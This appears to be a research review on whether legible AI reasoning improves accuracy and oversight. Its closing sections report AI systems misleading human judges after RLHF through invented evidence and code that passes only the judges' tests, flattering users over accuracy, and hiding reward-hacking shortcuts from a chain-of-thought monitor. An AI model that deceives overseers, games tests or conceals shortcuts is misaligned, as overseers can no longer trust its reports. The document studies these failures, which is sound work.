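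Many experiments with provers measure the verifier's accuracy, so they can't show whether training made the prover more or less accurate. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained GPT-4o to exchange messages with GPT-4o mini about whether a program was correct. In the best versions, the verifier's accuracy rose by about 11% compared with a verifier trained by itself. The verifier could have improved this much even if explaining had taught GPT-4o nothing about programming.

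## Is the reasoning that works best also the easiest to follow?

Experiments with provers and transfer rewards test what happens when developers train a model to be clear. Most models have had no such training. If good reasoning were naturally clear, the most accurate of these models would also be the easiest to follow.

### Finishing a stronger model's reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared 12 reasoning models whose full chains of thought can be read. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from American law school admission tests. They cut each chain off at many points, about three sentences apart, and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continue from each opening to an answer.

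The procedure resembles the transfer reward, but here it only measures the models and doesn't train them. A model's score is the average accuracy of the weak models over all the cut-off points:

usefulness = average, over all cut-off points, of the share of problems the weak model gets right

Suppose a weak model gets 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of problems right after reading a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of one model's reasoning. The usefulness of that reasoning is the average, 60%. If another model's reasoning gives 20%, 20%, 30% and 90%, its usefulness is 40%. The weak model does equally well after reading all of either model's reasoning, but the second model's helps it less before then. Only chains of thought that reached the right answer count, so a model's own mistakes don't lower its score.

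| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
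| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for usefulness.

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness. (A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.) Their confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 is far too narrow for a sample of only 12 models. With so few, a correlation of −0.39 could easily be chance. The correlation between the overall ranks in the table is only about −0.17, and it becomes about +0.27 without the two GPT-OSS models. The results make a close match between accuracy and usefulness unlikely, but they are weak evidence that better reasoners are harder to follow.

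Much of the difference between models is in how much they write. OpenReasoning-32B used 5,716 tokens on average and Gemma-3-12B used 686, and longer reasoning tended to be more useful (a correlation of 0.68). Developers have a reason to prefer short reasoning because every token costs money, and Roytburg and colleagues suspect that this is why GPT-OSS-120B leaves out steps a weaker model needs. But length doesn't fully explain the usefulness ranking, which stayed broadly similar after they adjusted for it. The correlation with accuracy also barely changed, at −0.37. To check whether some models scored well just by mentioning the answer early, they counted only the text before the right answer first appeared, and the ranking was much the same.

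The experiment may have made wordy models look less accurate than they are. It limited each response, including the reasoning, to 8,192 tokens, a quarter of what DeepSeek allowed when it tested R1. A model that writes at length is more likely to reach the limit before it gives an answer.

Strong models also had little advantage as teachers. In *TeachBench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had various models teach a small Qwen model the topics behind 166 mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. The teachers never saw the questions. The student scored 60.5% without help, 64.9% with just a list of the topics, and 66.5% after lessons from a copy of itself. After lessons from much stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, it scored at most 68.2%, a gain of less than three questions over the copy's lessons. In physics and chemistry, lessons from three strong models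 lowered the student's score by 3 to 6 points, but so did the list of topics.

### Can a weak model check the reasoning?

Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether complete chains of thought were right. Some of the wrong chains came from problems that most of the 12 models had failed. To create others, a larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through correct reasoning and edited the rest to match.

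In mathematics, weak models were better at judging the reasoning of models that ranked highly for usefulness. The clearest difference was in precision, the share of rejected chains of thought that were wrong. With Phi-3-Mini as the judge, usefulness and precision correlated at 0.90 for planted mistakes and 0.87 for natural ones. After adjusting for length, these correlations fell to 0.84 and 0.48.

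On natural mistakes, the weak judges had an average F1 score of 85 for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 80 for Kimi's, but only 47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. They did better with the smaller and less accurate GPT-OSS-20B, at 63. Some of these differences may exist because the models got different problems wrong. The planted mistakes allow a fairer comparison, and on those the judges' score for GPT-OSS-120B was much closer to the others, at 83 compared with 90 for DeepSeek-R1 and 93 for Kimi.

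On the law school puzzles, more useful reasoning led to fewer false alarms about planted mistakes, but it didn't help the weak judge catch more of them. On the science questions, it had no reliable benefit. The 0.77 correlation between usefulness and precision for planted mistakes disappeared after adjusting for length, and the correlation for natural mistakes was negative.

Roytburg and colleagues think the weak models lacked the knowledge to judge the science. Checking a claim about an enzyme, unlike redoing a multiplication, requires knowing something about the enzyme. An overseer who lacks the relevant facts may be unable to check a model's steps, however clearly the model sets them out.

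### What people find easy to follow

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared how easily people could follow a piece of reasoning with how much a model learned from it. It used questions about events that overlap in time. In one, a man worked for a university from 1965 to 1966, and the model had to find who else employed him in those years. The answer was a museum where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

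They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on correct answers to such questions, each with one of four kinds of reasoning. The first was DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought. GPT-4o mini wrote the second, a summary of R1's reasoning, and the third, an explanation of the answer. A simple program generated the fourth, which named the type of overlap and quoted the relevant fact. Separately, 100 people rated examples of the reasoning from 1 to 5, with 25 people for each kind.

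| Average rating | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Program's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Three of the four models did best after training on R1's reasoning, which people found hardest to follow. The program's reasoning, which people found easiest, was among the least useful for training.

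This doesn't show that R1 would reason worse if it wrote more clearly. The experiment measured what other models learned from R1's text, and R1 never changed. R1's reasoning was also much longer than the summaries, which had to be under 100 words, so the models may have benefited from the extra detail rather than from whatever made it hard to read. Cetin and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where explanations written for a student made better training material.

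The task may also be a poor test of whether clear reasoning helps, because models could do it without much reasoning. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a longer paper on the same research, the smaller Qwen model scored 60.3% after training on answers alone and 52.9% after training on the program's correct reasoning. It scored 63.9% after training on reasoning in which the program deliberately picked the wrong type of overlap and the wrong fact but still gave the right answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned the format of the reasoning and ignored its meaning. A larger Llama model did slightly better with correct reasoning than with incorrect reasoning, but did best with none.

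R1's reasoning ranked third for usefulness to weak models in the comparison of 12 models, but people rated it lowest here. The tasks were different, but this suggests that reasoning a weak model can follow may not be easy for a person to follow. Repetition and changes of direction can tire a human reader, while a small model may benefit from seeing every step written out.

### When the words stop making sense

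Reasoning can also become hard to follow because it departs from ordinary language. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites research in which leading models used words in ways that seem unnatural to people. When OpenAI reported on a case of misbehaving AI agents, it printed plain-language versions of their reasoning next to the originals, presumably because the originals were hard to understand.

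Some of the newest models are harder to oversee through their chains of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, and said that Astra could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still described the model's reasoning as legible. A model can become harder to monitor even if its reasoning stays readable. Davies and Bearman explain that monitoring also depends on other conditions, including whether the model needs to write its reasoning down and whether the text reflects what the model is doing.

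Strong reasoning doesn't require strange prose. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), another model rated DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and two Gemini 2.5 models above 99% for legibility on difficult tasks. GPT-OSS-120B was the model that came 11th for usefulness to weak models. The two results are compatible because every sentence can be easy to read while the text leaves out steps a weaker reader would need.

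Removing seemingly meaningless text from a chain of thought might make the model less accurate. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds the same sequence of filler to every question to test whether irrelevant text can help. The filler can't carry information about any particular problem, but it can still improve the answers. This may be because the model can do more computation before answering. That can't be the only reason, because some fillers work better than others, and adding text also changes the positions of the words around it.

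The researchers chose the meaningless text in that experiment, so its usefulness there doesn't show that the odd phrases models write for themselves are useful. Those phrases could equally be a harmless habit that training doesn't discourage because it rewards only correctness.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

DeepSeek tested a direct remedy for one kind of hard-to-read reasoning. Its model R1-Zero, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. When training R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward for using a single language:

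language reward = words in the intended language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

A chain of thought with 180 English words out of 200 would earn a reward of 0.9 if the intended language was English. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but kept to one language throughout when the reward was included. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies the drop by saying that people prefer the more readable output.

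This is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison between different models, because the two versions differed only in the reward. But it is only one comparison, with a small model, and the drop in coding could be partly due to chance. The reward is also a very rough measure of clarity, because a model can get the full reward for reasoning that is entirely in English but impossible to follow.

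Other experiments conflict on whether mixing languages helps. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models were significantly more accurate on 500 mathematics problems when they could switch freely between English and Chinese than when they had to use one language. The researchers traced the switching to training that rewards only correctness, and think it is a strategy that helps with hard problems. But *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script made them notably more accurate.

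These results may be compatible if performance depends on how well the model can reason in the language it has to use. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes earlier research in which requiring models to reason in the user's language made the reasoning easier to check but reduced accuracy, especially for languages with little training data. The same requirement could help on questions about the user's own culture. Making a chain of thought readable might therefore reduce accuracy little or not at all if the overseer reads English, but much more if the overseer reads only a less common language.

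### What comparisons between models can't show

Faster typists often make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have had more practice, but almost any typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. We would therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the effect of speeding up if we only compared fast typists with slow ones.

The same problem affects comparisons between language models. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2-Thinking differ in size, training data and how much they write, and any of these could affect both accuracy and clarity. Training a single model to be clearer would avoid most of these differences. That training could raise the model's accuracy even if the clearest models are less accurate on average, or lower it even if they are more accurate. Roytburg and colleagues give a similar warning about their results with weak judges, since making reasoning more useful to weak models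 might not make it easier to check.

In the comparisons, the most accurate model came 11th out of 12 for clarity, so an overseer can't assume that a more accurate model will be easier to check. But Kimi's results show that reasoning can be good without becoming obscure.

Following one model through training gives better evidence. Yu and colleagues did this with the small Qwen model they later rewarded for clear reasoning. They trained it on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correctness, and used the same test with GPT-4o mini to check whether the Qwen model's reasoning was sufficient by itself. Its reasoning became less sufficient on 17 of the 40 kinds.

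Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with clearer reasoning (a correlation of 0.57), mainly because of puzzles on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where accuracy rose by less, the reasoning usually became less sufficient. The model learned to write out the equations it was using on geometry problems, but on puzzles that involved flipping and cropping a grid of numbers, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

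Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need its reasoning on puzzles where that reasoning was vague and had little influence on the answer, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On those puzzles, this copy did about 5 points better on average. On the others, the model that reasoned first did 18 points better. In this small model, then, accuracy and clarity improved together mostly where the written steps contributed to the answer.

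Making the answer depend more on the written steps might therefore improve both, but the details of the reward matter. *CRoS* (2026) tests two rewards that a model earns if cutting its chain of thought short changes its answer. Models learned to put less useful information in their reasoning, which made their answers closer to guesses and so easier to change. Only 27% to 30% of their chains of thought explicitly worked out the final answer. With a different reward, based on scrambled chains of thought, 74% did, and accuracy was higher than with correctness-only training, even though the reasoning was slightly shorter. This reward favors reasoning that the model's own answer depends on, so the accuracy gain isn't evidence that writing for a weaker reader helps.

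## What does a less expert reviewer add besides catching errors?

A reviewer can affect work before reading any of it, because people who expect to justify a decision may make it differently. Psychologists call this expectation "accountability." It resembles expecting to teach, but the listener also judges the explainer, which makes it the closest human parallel to working for an overseer. The review by Aleksovska et al. (2019) covers 266 experiments on accountability.

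### When people expect to justify themselves

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must know that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should want accuracy, care more about how people reach a decision than which one they reach, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

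Tetlock had tested several of these conditions with Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger in an experiment published in 1989. Participants gave their thoughts on controversial political issues, and some expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know. Participants who knew the listener's politics moved their stated views towards the listener's, while those who didn't know had no position to match, so they considered the issues from more sides and anticipated objections. Participants who had already committed themselves to a position put most of their effort into defending it.

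An earlier experiment by Tetlock (1983) shows why the timing matters. Everyone read the same evidence about a criminal case, but half read the evidence against the defendant first and half read it last. Within each half, some people never expected to justify their verdict, some learned before reading that they would have to, and some learned only afterwards. People who never expected to justify their verdict were more likely to think the defendant guilty if they read the damaging evidence first. The order influenced people who learned afterwards just as much, but it did not influence those who learned before reading.

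This suggests that accountability can change how people reason, not only what they are willing to say. The people who learned late that they would be accountable had the same motive to give a respectable answer, but they had already taken in the evidence carelessly. A reasoning model asked to explain its answer only after settling on it is in a similar position.

Accountability can also improve accuracy when some answers are better than others. In *Effects of Rater Accountability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 undergraduates worked through a manager's in-tray, watched a video simulation, and then rated the performance they had seen. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately than those who didn't.

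Making people think harder doesn't always help, though. In another experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, participants predicted students' grades from one useful fact, such as how many hours they studied, and sometimes from irrelevant details as well. The irrelevant details made everyone's predictions less extreme. The effect was larger for people who expected to justify their predictions, apparently because they were trying to use everything they had been given.

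Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about their audience's opinions. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Does the audience have to be an expert?

A weaker overseer can meet Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the audience be reasonably well informed, because the audience doesn't have to know more than the person it questions. A lawyer cross-examining an engineer about a collapsed bridge may know much less about bridges and still notice that the engineer never checked the load. But people have little reason to be careful if they expect questions from a listener who can't tell a careful argument from a careless one.

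Some indirect evidence comes from experiments in which students graded their own essays. Students who expected to explain, justify and defend the grade to another person gave themselves lower grades, and a follow-up experiment ruled out the audience's status as the explanation. They graded themselves lower because somebody would be able to connect the grade to them and evaluate it, which made them think about the essay's weaknesses. However, status isn't the same as knowledge of the subject, and the experiments measured how students judged their essays, not whether they wrote better ones.

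### Answering for the method or for the result

An overseer can ask how someone reached an answer (process accountability) or only whether it turned out right (outcome accountability). Psychologists have generally favoured process accountability, because people who answer only for results can become anxious about them without learning how to improve them. Training a model only on whether its answers are correct is a kind of outcome accountability, but the training itself changes the model's weights, whereas a person held responsible for a result has to work out what to change.

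Holding people accountable for their process rather than their results helps on some tasks but not others. In experiments published in 2011, Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga asked people to predict outcomes from several clues. When each clue added a fixed amount to the outcome, people who had to justify their process predicted better than people held accountable for their results. This advantage disappeared when the effect of one clue depended on another. Having to justify a method seems to encourage people to look for rules they can state, which helps only if such rules fit the task. Explaining caused similar problems for both people and language models on patterns with exceptions.

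In a ten-month tournament on forecasting world events, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be accountable for how they made their predictions, for how accurate the predictions were, for both, or for neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Contrary to what many psychologists would have expected, those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their process. The gap grew over time, perhaps because the forecasters accountable for accuracy had many chances to learn from their mistakes.

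Forecasters held accountable for their process did share more useful knowledge, and people who read what they wrote became more accurate. The explanations therefore helped the readers more than the writers, much as they did in most of the experiments where one language model taught another. Forecasters held accountable for both process and outcomes made better forecasts than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes.

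### Reviewing code

Software companies do something like this experiment every day when they review code. Before a programmer's change becomes part of a shared program, a colleague usually reads it and can ask for revisions. The colleague is often no better a programmer than the author and almost always knows less about that change.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. Of the 873 programmers surveyed, 44% gave finding defects as the main reason for reviewing code. But of 570 review comments, only 14% were about defects. About 29% suggested improvements that didn't change what the code did, such as clearer names or a simpler structure. Many of the others were attempts to understand the change. Reviews also spread knowledge around the team and sometimes produced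 a different solution to the problem.

A count of comments understates the value of catching errors, since one serious defect can matter more than dozens of unclear names. Still, the same pattern appears outside Microsoft. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Moritz Beller and colleagues (2014) found that about three-quarters of the changes made during review in two open-source projects concerned how easy the code was to maintain, and a quarter concerned what it did.

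Google introduced code review to force programmers to write code that other programmers could understand, according to *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018). That is a reason to have a reviewer who doesn't already know the code. But clear code mainly benefits the people who later have to change the program, and it can still contain mistakes.

The best evidence that preparing for a reviewer helps the author comes from Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Some authors had annotated their changes before review, explaining what each part was for. Reviewers found far fewer defects in these changes, and usually none. Cohen argues that authors who go back over their code to explain it find their own mistakes first, as programmers do when they explain code to a rubber duck.

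The annotations might instead have led reviewers to look less closely, or careful programmers might have been more likely to write them. Cohen read a sample of the reviews and saw signs that reviewers were still paying attention, which counts against the first explanation. Authors weren't randomly assigned to annotate their code, so the second remains possible. Cohen's company also sells code review software, which is a possible conflict of interest.

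Reviewers of AI-written code likewise do more than look for bugs. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Miku Watanabe and colleagues (2025) followed 567 changes that programmers made with the coding agent Claude Code and submitted to open-source projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the accepted changes needed no further modification. The other accepted changes needed work such as fixing bugs, adding documentation or following the project's own conventions. A reviewer may know those conventions even if a more capable programmer does not. These revisions improved the submitted code, but they are not evidence that the agent wrote better code the next time.

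### When a computer has already checked the proof

With most kinds of work, it is hard to separate what a reviewer adds by catching errors from everything else. Some of the mathematics that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 makes this easier. The proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so a human reader has almost no errors left to find. (One possible error is that the formal statement differs from the result people care about. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked this for one such proof and found that the statement was correct, although its bound was slightly weaker than the main paper's.)

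*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives faster methods for two problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many researchers had come to assume that no method could do much better. The paper lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For APSP, which is finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, it lowers the exponent from the textbook method's 3 to 2.9995. The 3SUM improvement would save less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, but it refutes an assumption on which researchers had based many other results.

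An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Instead, the model found an algorithm for attacking the problem those constructions relied on, writing 16 million tokens with no human input. In September, Anthropic gave the algorithm to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, two experts on this kind of problem, who spent the following weeks reworking it.

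They kept the central algorithm but changed much of the rest. The model had invented steps where published results would do, so they replaced these steps with citations. They also removed unnecessary algebraic language and added missing references to earlier work. They made the randomised algorithm deterministic and extended it to a harder version of the problem, in which the questions arrive one at a time. They used this extension to refute three further conjectures.

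The Lean check came only after they had finished writing, so they had to satisfy themselves that the argument was right without it. But the improvements went well beyond correcting errors. A deterministic algorithm is a stronger result than a randomised one, even if both proofs are valid.

### A simpler proof that saves less

Nine days after this paper appeared, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a shorter route to the same kind of result. Both proofs rest on a way to compute selected entries of a large table without computing the rest. Each entry comes from multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products, for instance p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Karingula and Lovett build their version on this identity:

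sum over j = 1, 2, 3 of [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

Here p₃ is 0 and q₃ is −q₁ − q₂, while the x's and y's can be any numbers. Suppose the p's are 2 and 3 and the q's are 4 and 5, so the entry should be 8 + 15 = 23. If every x and y is 1, the six products in the sum are 15, −1, 24, −2, −8 and 1, which add up to 29. Subtracting the last product, 2 × 3 = 6, gives 23.

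The rule uses seven multiplications instead of two, but because the x's and y's are free, Karingula and Lovett can choose them so that six of the products also help to compute other entries. The seventh is used for only one entry, and the algorithm can skip it when that entry isn't needed. Applying the rule repeatedly to blocks of the table produces the saving.

Somebody who has never studied the field can check that identity by hand. In exchange for this legibility, Karingula and Lovett accepted weaker exponents and didn't try to optimise them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams made a similar choice on a smaller scale, noting that they could have improved their exponents slightly but had concentrated on a simpler presentation. These choices resemble the legibility tax, except that publishing a simpler, weaker proof leaves the stronger one available, whereas training a model to be clear can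 make it lose the ability to solve some problems.

### Simpler proofs within days

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed a similar course. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three terms can be made true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try, and the hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI announced a proof in late October that this is false, and Anthropic released its own proof.

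Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow, a complexity theorist, recommends in his post that readers start with O'Donnell's version. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

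Other readers worked out what the proofs implied. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) traces one of OpenAI's algorithms step by step on a three-variable example and separates the essential parts of the sixty-page proof from the engineering. Szeider calculated, as OpenAI's paper does not, that even the faster algorithm in that paper tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out that the result also refutes a related hypothesis, which neither company's paper had mentioned.

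Readers who had not found the proof themselves asked whether the algorithm was practical, which steps were essential and what else the theorem implied. None of this corrected a mistake. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it does not address these questions.

### Who did the improving?

The people who simplified these proofs had a good deal of help from AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used the public version of Claude for writing, figures and checking details. Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for alternative proofs and simplifications, then refined the argument with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas in their construction were their own, but ChatGPT was "invaluable in exploring definitions and proof approaches".

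Alman and Vassilevska Williams also weren't less expert in every respect. The Anthropic model had found an algorithm that they had missed, although they had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities. But they recognised which parts of the model's proof already existed in the literature, and they knew of other conjectures to which the algorithm applied. An overseer who is worse at solving a problem can still know more about related work. In that case, the improvement comes from the overseer's knowledge, which a listener who was merely weaker would not supply.

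A later experiment supports the same point. Vassilevska Williams had long suspected that one set of conjectures was false, and her student Shyan Akmal had written up their failed attempts to refute them. After seeing the model's proof, she gave publicly available Claude models those notes, a 1982 paper containing the missing identity, and the paper that stated the conjectures. By her account, the models needed only two simple prompts to reach the 3SUM result. She already knew that the approach would work and where to find the identity, so the experiment is little evidence of how soon anyone would have got there unaided. But it does suggest that an expert's unfinished ideas can take the place of a stronger model.

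Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the company's model found the core algorithm with no human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's page still classes it as mainly AI-generated text of which people understand "some parts". The rewriting may have helped readers, but it can't have helped the model find the algorithm, because it came after the discovery.

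The material a model produces may not explain much either. Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, and *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is his response to an OpenAI proof of the stronger form. Because there was a Lean version, Yuen presumed the proof was correct, but he expected to need time to digest it and found the accompanying document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". The model went beyond Yuen's method without first making its reasoning clear to him.

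These cases show that readers can improve a result whose proof is already valid, but not that the reasoner improved. To test that, researchers would have to ask a model to solve a hard problem, rewrite its solution for a less expert reader, and then try related problems. They would compare its performance with that of a second copy given the same solution in its prompt and the same amount of computation, but no reader to write for. None of the papers on these proofs includes such a comparison.

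## When does the benefit disappear or turn into harm?

An overseer can improve a model's reasoning only if the overseer's verdicts depend on how good the reasoning is. This condition can fail in several ways, some of which leave the model worse than it would have been without an overseer.

### When approval is the reward

Developers often train models on human ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

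In one task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one trained on general ratings of chatbots and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. In the second task, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that people also check programs with a few simple tests.

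People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The 35 experienced readers who judged the answers to questions had three minutes each time, not enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens properly. The ten students with programming experience who judged the programs had ten minutes.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
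|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three experiments. The last two columns include only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so people were accepting more wrong answers to the same problems. In the second experiment, their verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

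The trained Llama model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes contradicted itself. People behave similarly when they have to justify a view they are already committed to. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. In one case, people could see the mistake in the original model's tidy program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests. The trained model's tangled version passed 26.8% of them, but it passed every test its judge ran.

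In the published examples, the Llama model names its answer before arguing for it, so any improvement in accuracy had to come from changes to its weights. When Wen and colleagues rewarded right answers instead, accuracy rose and people were much less likely to be misled. But the arguments about the passages were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure.

### A dispute about the experiment

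*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and concludes that flaws in the training probably caused much of the effect. The code cut the text the Llama model saw to fit a 482-token limit. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

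They then repeated one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage. They didn't repeat the human judgements. They also found that about a third of the problems in the programming task were shortened, though they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

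Wen and colleagues say in a reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long source either. They add that shortening text is common in this kind of training.

The two results are consistent if they describe different overseers. When the overseer can compare an argument with the passage, a model can easily win approval by being right, but an overseer who can't make that comparison can reward only persuasiveness. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about human ratings in general, but it is still relevant to overseers who can't check what they read. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the judges' ability, so their results don't show how the harm changes with the capability gap.

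Later research also finds a conflict between approval and accuracy. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the highest rating to more than 80%. On one of the study's tests, it also clearly increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave a model different instructions about how to treat users, then pressured it in conversation to change its answers. The version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and a very flattering version 8.7%. In separate studies, users found the accurate version less satisfying than the others and trusted it less than the ordinary one. These differences came from instructions, not training, but a developer who used such ratings as a reward would be training against the most accurate version.

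### When training punishes what the model writes

A developer could also directly penalise reasoning in the chain of thought that an overseer dislikes. The model may then write different reasoning but behave the same way.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any finished model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

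If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start, about 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have seen the number fall from about 89 to about 80 and thought that the model was improving.

In a comparable run without this penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them, but it may not have caused the increase in shortcuts, which ordinary training can also produce.

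Unlike a penalty for admitting something, DeepSeek's reward for clarity, which favored reasoning in one language, gave the model no reason to hide what it was doing. But any reward that depends only on the text can improve the text without improving the reasoning, and some models have considerable control over what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than any other current model on a test of how well models control their chain of thought.

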